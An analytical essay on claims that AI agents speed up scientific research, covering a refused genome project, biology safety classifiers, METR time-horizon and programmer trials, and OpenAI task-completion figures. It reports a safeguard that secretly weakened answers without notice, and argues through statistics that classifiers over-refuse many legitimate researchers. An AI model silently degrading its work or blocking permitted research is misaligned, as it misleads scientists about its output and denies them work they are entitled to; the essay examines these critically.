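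Neither Maksymenko nor Haiqu appears to have published a comparison with the Oxford result. A useful comparison would name the genome and give the number of qubits and gates, and the share of letters each group recovered before any correction. Without those details, the project shows only that an agent working with an expert in quantum computing could turn a press announcement into a working quantum program. That is still some evidence of breadth, because the agent had to connect two subjects that few people know.

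### Why Fable refused

The genome project also ran into a limit unrelated to the agent's ability. Maksymenko told Koetsier that Anthropic's model Fable will not do such work if it goes "in the wrong direction", and that chemistry simulations also quickly hit restrictions. He considered this research valid but acknowledged that others could use the same tools for "completely harmful things".

He didn't say what he had asked for, so it is unclear which step Fable refused. The work he described was harmless. Changing a letter in a quantum state doesn't show how the change would affect a living virus, and is no more help in making one than changing a letter in a text file. But a request to mutate a viral genome can look much the same from a physicist testing an encoding as from someone who intends harm.

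Developers train models to decline dangerous requests. Because determined users sometimes get around that training, companies also use classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for forbidden subjects. Fortune (2026) reported that when Fable's biology safeguard is triggered, the request goes to a less powerful model and the user sees a notice. Fable's safeguard against certain AI research instead weakened the answers without telling the user, which drew heavy criticism. Without a notice, scientists could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do. Because the biology safeguard reroutes requests, a weaker model may have done part of any project that involves biology.

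When dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate classifier will block many legitimate users. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 10 million biology requests are malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly stopping 1% of the rest. It would stop 99 malicious requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones. Loosening it would help legitimate users but let more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says harmful and beneficial biology are often hard to tell apart, since work on a treatment sometimes requires making the dangerous substance that causes the disease.

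The usual answer is to check the user as well as the request. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Claude Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable but lacks the same safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos to people who defend computer systems and, through a trusted-access programme, to selected biology researchers. In August 2026, after the interview, Anthropic said it wanted to widen access to Fable's biology abilities through better classifiers and more trusted access, so some of Maksymenko's complaint may be out of date.

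### Whether the restrictions are justified

Anthropic argues that its own assessments show Fable could give a malicious user significant help, including capabilities the person could not find elsewhere. The best experimental evidence on the other side is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, and help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed the set. A lack of practical laboratory skill seems to be an obstacle that good written advice did not remove.

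The trial used models from mid-2025, about a year older than Fable and much weaker. It also tested beginners, so it cannot show how much a model would help someone with laboratory training. It is good evidence that people overestimated the danger of the older models, but it does not show that Fable is safe without restrictions.

Anthropic has two risk thresholds for help with chemical or biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds and a higher one for new kinds. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic sets these thresholds and judges its own models against them, and it has a commercial reason not to restrict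 its products more than it must.

Restricting Fable by default is reasonable on this evidence, because wrongly blocking a researcher wastes time, whereas wrongly allowing access could lead to deaths. But while a university virologist can show credentials and apply for trusted access, a physicist exploring genomics over a weekend has none to show. The restrictions are therefore most likely to stop the newcomers who, in Maksymenko's account, have the most to gain from these tools.

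## How much time the agents save

Maksymenko's figures for the time he saves are rough estimates made in conversation. He told Koetsier that agents probably cut half a year of his work to a week, which is 26 times faster. Koetsier gave the largest numbers in the interview. The table converts each claim into a ratio, counting five working days in a week and two in a weekend.

| Claim | Who made it | Times faster |
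|---|---|---|
| Half a year cut to a week | Maksymenko, about his own work | 26 |
| Half a year cut to a weekend | Maksymenko, about the doctoral work, and later Koetsier's article | 65 |
| A year cut to a couple of weeks, with no final result yet | Maksymenko, passing on a partner's feedback | 26 |
| Three years cut to a couple of days | Koetsier, about the genome project, and Maksymenko agreed | 390 |
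| "100x or even 1,000x" | Koetsier | 100 to 1,000 |

Koetsier's top figure, a 1,000-fold speedup, depends on his mistaken belief that the doctoral work took a year and a half. That is about 3,100 working hours, so an agent that redid it in three hours would be about 1,000 times faster. The work actually took half a year, so the agent would have had to redo it in about an hour to be that much faster. The genome ratio compares one part of a project with the whole project. The partner's ratio compares an unfinished project with a guess at how long it would otherwise have taken.

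Maksymenko also said in the interview that researchers can now "quickly validate some hypotheses over the weekend" instead of spending half a year or three years on a project. This claim is easier to believe than the ratios because validating a hypothesis is only one stage of a project.

### What the ratios leave out

The agent redid the doctoral work after Maksymenko had learned the subject, settled on a question and found a method that worked. It would be fairer to compare the agent's time with the time he would need today to redo the work without AI, knowing how it turned out. If he needed four weeks, a week with the agent would be four times as fast.

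Failed attempts can take up most of the time spent on a project. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, interviewed two leading contributors to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, most of their time went into ideas that did not work. METR then had six AI models try to improve on an existing record, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. More generally, METR has found that agents often beat people on small, cheap tasks but fall behind as the tasks get harder.

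The stages that an agent does not speed up soon dominate the total. Suppose calculation and programming take 70% of a project and an agent does them 26 times faster, while choosing the question and checking the output take as long as before. The whole project is then

1 / (0.3 + 0.7/26) ≈ 3

times faster. Even an infinitely fast agent would only raise this to 3.3. Checking can also take longer than before, as it did for the researcher who needed 43 exchanges to correct one of Pasqal's experiments.

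A similar problem arose when Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, since this does not mean they were doing eight times as much research. Assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

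The ratios also exclude the work of building Haiqu's platform, on which Maksymenko said the company had spent "quite a lot of time". Leaving this work out is fair for a customer, who only has to learn to use the platform, but if the doctoral work used the platform at all, it makes the ratios a less fair measure of what AI contributed.

Counting only the successes also inflates the ratio. If three out of four week-long attempts failed, each success would have taken four weeks on average, and the ratio would fall from 26 to 6.5.

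One user told Maksymenko that an agent can spend a weekend on ideas that had been set aside and that nobody would otherwise have tried. This may be the most valuable use of the agents, but a speed-up ratio can't measure it because there is no earlier time to compare with.

### A timed case from neutron crystallography

One of the few direct measurements comes from a field close to Maksymenko's. *NeuDiff Agent* (2026), by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Illinois, describes an agent that turns raw data from a neutron instrument into a crystal structure ready for publication. An experienced user needed 435 minutes to do this for a sample of the mineral scolecite. Over five runs with each model, the agent workflow averaged 86.5 minutes using Gemini 3.0 Pro and 94.4 minutes using GPT-OSS 120B, which is 5.0 and 4.6 times faster. These times include the user's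 work and the waiting. The structure passed the standard automatic check for publication without serious alerts.

The 435 minutes come from one person doing the job once. The researchers then turned a record of that session into a fixed list of prompts, so the agent followed steps they already knew would work. The user also supervised the agent closely, authorising each use of the scientific software, and the final check required seven corrections, which the agent proposed. The study is therefore a good test of how much time an agent saves an expert on a familiar task, but weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

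The agent saves almost six hours per dataset. If the system took 1,000 hours to build, which is only a guess, it would save that much time after about 175 datasets. A national laboratory could easily process that many, but a physicist working on a single thesis could not.

The two models finished within eight minutes of each other, although GPT-OSS 120B is weak by current standards, so most of the saving probably came from the surrounding software. The researchers credit the software's checks, which catch a wrong setting before anyone wastes time on the steps that depend on it.

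### METR's trials with programmers

The best-known experiment found that AI slowed programmers down. In 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for years, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

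Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is only of historical interest. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed still matters, because Maksymenko also seems to have estimated his speed by feel. But they were wrong by a factor of only about 1.4. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce his 26-fold speedup to about 18-fold, so if his estimate is far too high, the main reason is more likely to be the time he compared the agent's with.

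METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February (METR 2026). Programmers from the original group now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

The true saving could be much larger, because some programmers and tasks dropped out of the experiment. If the people who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, the average for those who remain will be too low. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

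By the autumn, people were estimating much larger gains in their own speed. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where employees guessed in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was unsure of that figure too.

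Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". The figures of 12 and 2 measure different things, so the employees may have been partly right about their own tasks even if the research as a whole sped up much less.

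### What a 50% time horizon means

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A 27-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 27 hours, or that it can do every shorter task.

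METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the researchers obtain the number. They first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then run the model on the tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. In its usual form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the result is one half, whatever *b* is. If *b* is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes 96% of one-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take nearly seven hours. Half a year of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, and for a single task of that length the formula gives 2.5%.

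A real project consists of many tasks, and an expert can check each one. Half a year of work is about 39 pieces of 27 hours each. An agent working alone, with an even chance of success on each piece, would complete the whole project about once in 550 billion attempts. If an expert recognised each failure and ordered another attempt, the agent would need about two attempts per piece and would eventually finish. In practice, the agent would fail some pieces every time, and the expert would miss some errors. But the calculation shows why Maksymenko's condition of expert guidance matters so much, since an agent that would almost never finish a project alone can be very useful under supervision.

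The horizon may not stay at 27 hours for long. Reaching 1,040 hours, or half a working year, would take just over five doublings. At the current rate, that would take about 19 months, until around the middle of 2028. But multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more steadily with each multiple of task length, but this pattern may not hold up to half a working year.

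METR's tasks also differ from research in ways that make them easier. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several that METR acknowledges: a program can score the tasks, nobody else is involved, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. A thesis has no scoring program, and a mistake in the first month can ruin the next five months of work.

METR has begun to test work that requires judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation is fairly close to choosing a research question, which Maksymenko did himself in the doctoral story.

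### How often agents finish research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents complete real research tasks that OpenAI staff give them. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of this rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

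Success varied a great deal with the type of work:

| Type of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, which also warns that seemingly finished work can need substantial correction.

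On this evidence, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own work is a few hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He argues that charts based on benchmarks badly exaggerate what agents can do in practice.

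Part of the gap arises because METR's task lengths are based on generally skilled programmers, while someone who already knows the particular field can be up to ten times faster. Maksymenko's doctoral story has the same problem, since he compares the agent with himself as a student rather than with the expert he is now.

An agent that fails half its tasks can still save a lot of time if its failures are quick to spot. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports a small internal poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so a weekend of agent work may cost more than the "almost for free" that Maksymenko's friend described.

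People still supply most of the ideas. The researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited humans with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. The share of a project that agents can speed up may therefore be growing.

### The believable part and how to test it

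Maksymenko's estimate is most believable for calculation and programming when the problem is well defined and he can check the answer. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, notes that by February 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. Such jobs would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but the agents had very clear specifications, as someone redoing a finished thesis would.

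The physics tests by You and colleagues show a similar pattern. A successful ten-hour run was more than 100 times faster than the original project, but even the best model failed most of its runs.

An agent could well have reconstructed half a year of known physics in a week, or even a weekend, with the original author guiding it. For a new half-year project, from choosing the question to getting a result that other physicists accept, an agent seems more likely to make the work a few times faster, though nobody has measured this for research like Maksymenko's. The measured savings are much smaller than the 26-fold saving of doing half a year's work in a week, and the fivefold saving in crystallography was on a routine task with a known method.

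A randomised trial could settle the question. Independent physicists would choose pairs of unpublished problems that they expected to take equally long, perhaps a month each, since half-year projects would make the trial very slow. One physicist would work on both problems in a pair, and a coin toss would decide which one they used an agent for. Participants would have to commit to both problems before the toss, or those who rely most on AI might drop out, as some of METR's programmers did.

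The physicists would log every hour they spent reading, writing prompts, checking output, learning the software and pursuing attempts they later abandoned. Failed projects would stay in the data. Other physicists would then grade the work without knowing which problems had involved an agent, and a common format would make it harder to guess from the style. Dividing each group's total human hours by its number of accepted results would show how much human time an accepted result took with and without AI.

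A small trial would be enough. If chance differences within a pair typically changed the ratio of hours by a factor of three, ten pairs would give the average speed-up to within roughly a factor of two. That is too crude to detect the 18% saving in METR's second experiment, but it would easily distinguish a 26-fold speed-up from a threefold one.
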